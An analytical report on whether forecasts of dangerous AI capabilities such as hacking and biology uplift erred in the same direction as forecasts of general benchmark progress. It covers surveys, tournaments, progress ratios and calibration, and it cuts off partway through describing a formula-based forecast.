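# Whether forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities erred in the same way as forecasts of general AI capabilities

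## What is being forecast and how errors are measured

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI models will be able to do, how well, and by when. Some forecasts concern general capability, meaning skill at tasks not chosen for their danger, such as mathematics, coding or operating a computer. Others concern dangerous capability, meaning skill that could help cause severe harm, such as hacking, help with biological weapons, or acting beyond human control. Between 2021 and 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast general capability would grow. Their record on dangerous capability is harder to interpret. Biology experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a troubleshooting test, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues,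 2025) collected the forecasts about the test, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) collected those about the novices.

Biologists seem to have underestimated AI in one study and overestimated it in the other, partly because the two forecasts were about different things.

### Four kinds of target

The easiest forecasts to score are those of results on hazard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks meant to measure a dangerous capability. Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking competitions in which contestants look for vulnerabilities in computer programs. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, ran a survey of 421 participants that included a question about what the best Cybench score would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared the answers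 with the actual results. Forecasting a Cybench score is much like forecasting a score on a mathematics benchmark.

A declared threshold is a danger level in a developer's safety policy that the developer itself announces it has reached. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels. High is for a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is for one that could open unprecedented new routes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the Astra model the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. An earlier version of the policy had more levels, and the AI Digest survey asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Forecasting a declared threshold means predicting the company's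 judgement as well as the model's ability. Sometimes the company also makes a forecast. OpenAI wrote in advance that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, an outcome it would also test for and judge.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without one. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. Parry and colleagues asked respondents what share of novices in each group would finish three core laboratory tasks. Large trials of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyse, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, while new models arrive from week to week. Uplift results are therefore few, and by the time they appear, newer models have usually replaced the ones tested.

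The last kind of forecast is about harm in the world. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and a 2028 without such an outbreak would barely test it, because someone who said 3% would also expect no outbreak. The question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even an outbreak would provide little evidence about AI until somebody traced its cause.

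One person can be too low on one of these targets and too high on another without any contradiction. A formula from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* makes the reason easy to see. The paper proposes predicting uplift from public benchmark scores with a regression:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift changes per point of that score. A forecaster of uplift has to estimate both the scores and the βs. Suppose she expects a biology score to rise by 20 points and thinks every ten points will let another 5% of novices finish a laboratory task. She therefore predicts an uplift of ten percentage points. The score actually rises by 40 points, but every ten points helps only another 1% of novices, so the uplift is four percentage points. She overestimated uplift even though she underestimated the score, because her β was five times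 the true value.

There are reasons to think a β can be small. Biology benchmarks mostly consist of short tasks on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the report of the laboratory trial, notes that such tasks miss hands-on skill and do not show whether a novice can get an expert-level answer out of the model. But β also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. That study had 57 participants, so the exact multiple deserves little weight, but the contrast with the laboratory trial is large. β also changes as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues,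 2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A forecast that was too high for 2025 might therefore have been about right a year later.

Uplift leads to harm only if somebody attempts the harm and gets past the obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the virology-test study, shows how much this affects experts' risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% the same experts gave without these assumptions. An expert could be years off in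 forecasting AI's performance on the virology test and still have a sensible view of the danger.

### Medians, resolution and calibration

Published forecasts are usually medians, the middle answer when all answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Researchers like the median because a few extreme answers have little effect on it, but it can hide disagreement. For example, the median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

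It also matters whose median is reported. Many of these studies compare domain experts with superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran several of the studies, invited superforecasters because of their results in geopolitical tournaments, so most had no special knowledge of AI or virology. It is unsettled which group deserves more trust. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise over the other on questions about advanced AI.

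The track record so far does not settle the question either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Yet in the study by Parry and colleagues, superforecasters came closest to the result of the laboratory trial. Perhaps superforecasters expect less from AI than experts do, which makes them less accurate where AI moved fast and more accurate where it didn't, but two studies are not enough to be sure.

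Resolution means deciding a question's outcome under its written rules, which is often not straightforward. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework, so the question was never resolved. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, Epoch AI first reported a year-end score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which changed the measured errors of forecasts that had already been made.

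A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, so one such thing happening does not show that she was wrong. The survey's median participant gave the higher OpenAI rating a 30% chance. Epoch AI treats this as an underestimate, but the fact that the event happened is weak support for that on its own. If a rival had given it 60%, the outcome would favour the rival's forecast by only two to one. The reasons participants wrote down provide better support. Many did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons, and Epoch AI judges that by the end of 2025 a model seemed to have met that bar.

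A set of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too low, which a single forecast cannot. If someone gives 30% to each of ten unrelated events, about three should happen. Seven or more would happen only about 1% of the time if her probabilities were right, so it would then be fair to call them too low. This calculation assumes the events are unrelated, but a single strong new model can push a developer past several thresholds in the same month. Ten questions that all depend on the same model provide much less evidence than ten separate ones. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short-range, precisely worded questions need not carry over to long-range, vague ones, and many questions about danger are vague.

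Forecasts have a directional bias when their errors tend to fall on one side of the outcome, and this is separate from how large the errors are. A forecaster who misses by 20 points every time, half the time too high and half too low, is inaccurate but has no directional bias. Someone whose forecasts are always five points too low is more accurate but clearly biased. Saying that two sets of forecasts erred in the same way means, first of all, that they were biased in the same direction.

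### Three forms of error and the progress ratio

How error is measured depends on what was forecast. For a score or success rate, the error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and a forecast below the outcome is an underestimate. For a date, the error is the number of months or years between the forecast and the actual date, and a forecast that is too late counts as an underestimate. For a probability, error can be measured only across a group of forecasts, for the reasons just given.

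Measuring date errors only on resolved questions makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating AI progress than they are. Suppose a hundred people forecast in 2024 that AI would reach various milestones in 2032. By the end of 2026, the only resolved questions are about milestones AI has already reached, so every forecast date that can be scored was too late. The questions where the forecast date will prove too early are still open.

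Scores on different benchmarks are also hard to compare directly, because ten points may be a month's progress on one and two years' on another. The progress ratio gets around this by dividing the gain that happened by the gain the forecaster expected:

progress ratio = (outcome − baseline) / (forecast − baseline)

The ratio is the actual gain divided by the forecast gain, with both measured from the best score at the time of forecasting. A ratio of 1 means that progress matched the forecast, above 1 means the forecast was too low, and below 1 means it was too high. For example, if the best model scores 20% on a hacking benchmark and forecasters expect 50% in a year, the forecast gain is 30 points. If the score turns out to be 65%, the actual gain is 45 points, so the ratio is 45/30, or 1.5, and progress was 50% faster than forecast.

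The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, grades its own predictions with a measure similar to this ratio. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means on pace with the scenario, and puts 2025 at about 65% of that pace on the quantitative predictions. One of them was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would go from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score was 74.5%, which gives a ratio of 2.5/13, or about 0.2, by the formula above, so forecasts of general capability can also be much too high.

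The ratio is sensitive to the baseline. If a new model had already raised the invented hacking score to 35% when people made their forecasts, the expected gain would be only 15 points and the actual gain 30, so the ratio would be 2. This problem arose in the AI Digest survey. The best SWE-bench Verified score known to participants was 55% at first and 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the organisers updated the reference numbers only several weeks after the survey opened.

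The ratio misleads most near the top of a benchmark. Suppose a bolder forecaster had said 90% for the hacking test, and that faulty questions keep anyone from scoring above 95%. Even a model that found every valid task trivial would give a ratio of only 75/70, or 1.07, so the forecaster would look almost exactly right however badly she had misjudged the technology. Real benchmarks have similar ceilings. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, and in its own runs the models had together solved 87% of the problems. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a human expert baseline counts as 1. The highest possible average is about 1.82, and some participants in the survey forecast more than that.

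Benchmark ceilings can distort a comparison between dangerous and general capabilities. The ratio of outcome to forecast can reach 2 or 3 on a hazard benchmark with plenty of room for scores to rise, but on a coding benchmark where scores are already near the maximum, it can do so only if the forecast was low. Some of any gap between the two might therefore be due to how much room each benchmark had left.

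### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses could account for how the two records compare, and more than one of them could be partly right.

One possibility is that both kinds of forecast share a bias. The same model writes code and looks for security holes, so people who underestimate the model should underestimate both skills. *AI 2027* makes this assumption in its story, where training a model to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. If this is right, forecasts by the same people over the same period should show similar progress ratios on a hacking benchmark and on general ones. The main reason for doubt is that particular skills do not always follow the average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once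 people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

Another hypothesis is that the errors depend on the type of target. Forecasts of hazard benchmarks would then err much as forecasts of other benchmarks do, while forecasts of uplift and harm would err differently, possibly in the opposite direction. The biology forecasts fit this hypothesis well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* allows for a further split by subject, since the benchmarks that predict uplift in biology may differ from those that predict it in hacking.

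Much of the difference may also be only apparent, caused by how developers word their thresholds and how hard testers try. OpenAI defines its levels by what a capability "could" do, which leaves room for judgement, and a developer that cannot rule a capability out may declare the threshold reached as a precaution. The room for judgement is wide at present because current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Results can also depend on capability elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through better tools and prompts, more computing budget or the removal of safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the same model can look weaker when tested with novices than when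 tested alone. A forecast may therefore look too high after a weak test but too low after a thorough one. If wording and effort explain most of the gap between the two records, the gap should shrink when both are held fixed.

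## How forecasts of general AI capability erred

### Early underestimates

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prize money by forecasting. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would have on each of four benchmarks in June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) calls two of the benchmarks the most notable: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

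The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%, a progress ratio of about 7.5. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. The progress ratio depends heavily on the deadline. Google's Minerva model raised the best score from about 7% to 50% on the day the question closed, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The three-year error in timing is a more reliable measure because it barely depends on the exact deadline.

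MMLU scores also rose faster than expected, to 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. On both MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range that forecasters had thought 90% likely. A video-recognition benchmark ended slightly above its forecast, at 75.3% against 73.0%. Forecasters overestimated progress only on a robustness test, in which a model has to recognise small images altered to fool it. They expected 70.4%, and the best model scored 66.6%. One benchmark is limited evidence, but it shows that these forecasters did not underestimate AI on every task.

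Low effort and software constraints may not fully explain the forecasters' errors. The prize money averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast 2026 MATH scores without those limits. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

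In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a larger tournament on Metaculus, another forecasting platform. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for bias by looking at where each outcome fell within the range of possibilities that forecasters had given. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should fall in each tenth of the range about equally often. They did so across all the questions together, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers.

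Prieto suggests that AI may have done well on tests while the world around it changed slowly, but doubts this reading. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The tournament is therefore good evidence that people underestimated benchmark scores, but it is a poor measure of how well they foresaw the effects of AI.

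### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked superforecasters and domain experts similar questions. It ran from June to October, so the participants could learn from Minerva's result. They still gave low probabilities to what happened next on MATH, on MMLU, on QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these figures:

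| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts were not terrible, especially since the same improvements in language models led to all four outcomes. The superforecasters are harder to excuse, because they gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%.

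Some of the gap between the groups may have come from who knew about a recent result. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had reached 50% at about the time that round closed, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about it. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later round, but not by enough.

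Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about new technology does not explain their low AI forecasts either. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

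### People who follow AI closely

After the first year of his contest, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, giving probability ranges for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023 and explaining his reasons. The MATH score was 69.6%, and the MMLU score was 86.4%, respectively slightly below and somewhat above his medians. Both were well inside his ranges. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

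Steinhardt listed the ways in which models might improve and guessed how many points each would add. Most of the improvements on his MATH list happened, although he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. The Hypermind crowd had an extra month and could read his forecasts, yet it badly underestimated MMLU again. In July its median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give about 74%. The contrast between his forecasts and the crowd's suggests that part of the early bias came from not looking closely at what models could already do, though he acknowledges that two benchmarks are not much of a track record.

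By 2025, people who followed AI closely no longer clearly tended to underestimate progress on general benchmarks. Participants in the AI Digest survey were mostly right about it, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in that survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

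*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, based on an average over categories such as benchmarks and revenue. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally instead, the average rises to 75% and the median to 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

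The grade for coding ability is even more sensitive to method. It is based on a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates time horizons from sets of software tasks. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as the AI Futures Project's first published curve, but that curve contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the project's model. The forecast for perhaps the most important quantity in the scenario was therefore either about 50% too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which version is used.

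Unlike benchmark scores, revenue exceeded forecasts. OpenAI's annualised revenue (current monthly revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion *AI 2027* forecast. Cotra expected a total of $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025, and the survey's organisers put the outcome at $30.5 billion. The Metaculus tournament seemed to show the reverse, with benchmark scores ahead of expectations and everything else behind.

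### Faster than expected again

The errors changed direction in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), who work on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Their median estimate had been that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.

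In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a one in five chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was also clearly too low, as she wrote in a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

She also forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The best model scored 154 in January, and she expected 169 by December. Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The gain was therefore 20 points rather than the 15 she forecast, a progress ratio of 1.3 with seven weeks of the year left. Her forecast was close to the existing trend of 15.5 points a year, so she missed because progress sped up.

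In the same January post she named ten tasks. She was about 80% sure AI would be able to do five of them by the end of 2026, and about 20% sure of the other five. In mid-August she reviewed the list with help from two AI models. Among the easier tasks, AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematical olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, and could probably produce a passable visual novel. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, AI was still far from organising a wedding, but AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, which she took to meet the spirit of her prediction about publishing in a top journal.

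Four of the first five and one of the second five happened, which is what her probabilities implied for the whole year. Her forecast was still wrong, because much of this happened with more than four months left. She judged progress to be 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also warned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier than average for AI.

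Larger expert panels were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 330 experts, from computer scientists to economists, and 60 superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

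The test behind this seemingly enormous error had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The forecast was clearly too low, but a few problems either way would greatly change the size of the error.

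Time horizons provide a better test. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

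The experts had expected the gain to take more than eight months, but over four-fifths of it came within three weeks. Their forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, much slower than the estimates Kokotajlo and Lifland had published a few weeks before. The forecast will prove an underestimate if the record passes 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which seems very likely because Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

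### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them before 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to another. An unreleased AI model proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time, and OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

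In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, while working with the company's Claude model. The claimed proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released the Lean code before any written paper (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

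In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 20.4% probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The median superforecaster gave 20.5%. It is still unclear whether both groups were wrong by years. As the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

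Because of the two-year wait, Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%, and that forecast will almost certainly look good. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Even 2030 is uncertain, because the Clay Institute took seven years from publication to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier. The Riemann proof may take especially long, because the institute has said that a computer check alone does not meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Someone who gave 20% for 2030 could therefore score well on the question despite having badly misjudged AI.

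The forecasts for 2040 are better evidence of what people thought of AI, because the Clay Institute's delays matter much less over 15 years. The median expert gave 60%, so many experts thought there was a substantial chance that AI would not contribute to even one solution in that time. AI produced or helped to produce two within about a year. This is good evidence that they underestimated AI at mathematics, whatever the official answer for 2030 is.

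Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is even stricter, requiring the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median answer was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. The Riemann proof seems not to qualify, because Alpöge and Claude worked together. The Navier–Stokes proof might qualify once a journal publishes it. If that happens soon, the median will have been about nine years too late.

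People closer to the work were less far off, but not all of them expected a Millennium problem to be solved when it was. Mayland's forecast relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. A competitor, OpenAI, produced the first solution after about 20 months. Its staff had set the model on all six remaining problems a week before the announcement, and the researcher Noam Brown said that they had not expected it to solve any, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

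People discuss the Millennium forecasts now because AI solved the problems early, so these forecasts make the bias look stronger than a random sample of date forecasts would.

### How strong the bias was, and for whom

The forecasts with a known starting point allow a rough comparison:

| Forecast | Made by | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind contest | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
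| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | 0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | Expert panel | 7% | 14% | 33% or more | At least 3.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | Cotra | 154 | 169 | 174 by November | At least 1.3 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | At least 0.8 |

The two highest ratios, 7.5 and 3.6, come from benchmarks on which models had barely started to score. When the expected gain is only six or seven points, one good model can produce a gain several times larger, so these ratios exaggerate how badly people misjudged the technology as a whole. The lowest ratio covers only a few months on a benchmark where scores were already close to the ceiling. The index is probably the fairest single measure because it combines many benchmarks, but it tests only one person's forecast.

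Broad groups of forecasters strongly underestimated progress throughout the period. Contest forecasters in 2021, tournament participants in 2022 and panel experts in 2025 all expected AI to reach given scores years later than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the 18 months to October 2026 and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

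Superforecasters may have caught up with the experts since 2022. Their median on the panel's time-horizon question was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected models to manage eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. Their forecasts are therefore less likely to be too low, but both groups' forecasts on the time-horizon question were still below the trend.

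Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better, and their errors went in both directions. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were about right. *AI 2027* forecast faster progress for 2025 than occurred, as did Cotra on most benchmarks. In 2026 progress was about a third faster than Cotra forecast, and its speed also surprised the AI Futures Project. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. On that estimate, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, only a year after progress had fallen behind it. The five-month figure is very uncertain, because METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

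This group's bias shrank, and in 2025 it mostly disappeared or reversed. It returned in 2026, when progress accelerated and forecasts based on the earlier trend were too low. Forecasts for a year ahead were typically off by perhaps a third to a half of the expected progress, in either direction. It would therefore not be unusual for a forecast of dangerous capability to be too low by that much. Whether such an error shows a particular tendency to underestimate dangerous capabilities depends on how accurately the same people forecast general benchmarks in the same year.

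## Hazard and general benchmarks predicted by the same forecasters

Comparing forecasts from different studies can give the wrong answer about hazard benchmarks. The expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro had a progress ratio of at least 3.6. Suppose AI enthusiasts had a ratio of 2 on a hacking test only because they expected more of AI in general. Hacking would then wrongly look easier to forecast than programming. The date also matters, since Cotra expected too much AI progress in 2025 and too little in 2026. The method matters too, because a crowd's median and a fitted curve can be wrong for different reasons. The cleanest comparison therefore uses forecasters who predicted both hazard and general benchmarks at the same time, in the same way and for the same deadline. Any difference in their errors must then come from the benchmarks or from luck.

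Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025 come close to this, one from the people who answered the AI Digest survey and the other from a statistical formula.

### The AI Digest survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland found participants through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, and had 421 left after filtering the data (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, 73% of participants reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

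Few groups expected faster progress than this survey's respondents, so where their forecasts were too low, the public's would probably have been even lower.

The survey's forecast is the median of the participants' own median forecasts. All questions were optional. About 380 people answered the RE-Bench question and 345 the Cybench question, so the five forecasts come from heavily overlapping but not identical groups.

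| Benchmark | Skill | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Progress ratio | Ratio from the starting score after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | No o3 score |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | No o3 score |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
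| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Participants underestimated progress most on Cybench, where scores rose about 70% more than they expected. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose about 20% less than expected. Taken alone, these results look like evidence that people underestimate dangerous skills in particular.

The miss on Cybench was not enormous, though. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome, and 70% of the 130 valid ranges for Cybench included the actual score of 82%. That was the lowest share of the five benchmarks, but participants did worse on a question unrelated to danger, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was that revenue would rise from a stated $4.7 billion to $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The actual increase was 2.3 times the forecast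 increase, and only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

### What the o3 announcement changed

OpenAI announced its o3 model three weeks after the survey opened. Of the forecasters on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The medians in the table combine forecasts from people who knew about o3 with forecasts from people who did not.

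Mixing forecasts from before and after the o3 announcement matters most for FrontierMath, where the combined forecast seems almost perfect only because a large underestimate happened to offset a moderate overestimate. Before the announcement, the median was about 30 points below the eventual outcome, or near 11%, and o3's reported 24% exceeded it before 2025 began. After the announcement, the median was about 10 points too high. Measured from the best score known at the time, the progress ratio was therefore above 4 for the early group and about 0.6 for the later one.

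Even those figures are rough, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test and the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was only 18.7%. But one announcement changed the ratio on a general benchmark by far more than Cybench's ratio differs from that of any other benchmark in the table.

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Using that as the starting score lowers the progress ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept this result, because it took the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The best score they accepted in December was 62%, which gives a ratio of 0.7. The forecast was too high whichever starting score is used.

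Nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, even by May 2025. Two-thirds of the forecasters therefore answered when they could look up how good the new model was at mathematics and coding, but not at hacking. On OpenAI's internal set of professional hacking tasks, o3 scored 58%, against 23% for the earlier o1. If participants had seen a jump like that on Cybench, they would presumably have raised their forecasts, as they did for FrontierMath. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may therefore come from what the companies had published by January, and the Cybench starting score was out of date.

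### A forecast from a formula

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts for three of the same benchmarks in February 2025, shortly after the survey closed. Their method predicts a model's benchmark score from its release date in two steps.

The first step predicts the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and pick the one they prefer. The Elo system, best known from chess, turns these choices into a single number for each model. The researchers took the models that had a higher rating than every model before them and fitted a straight line:

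Elo = a × release date + b

The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × Elo + d))

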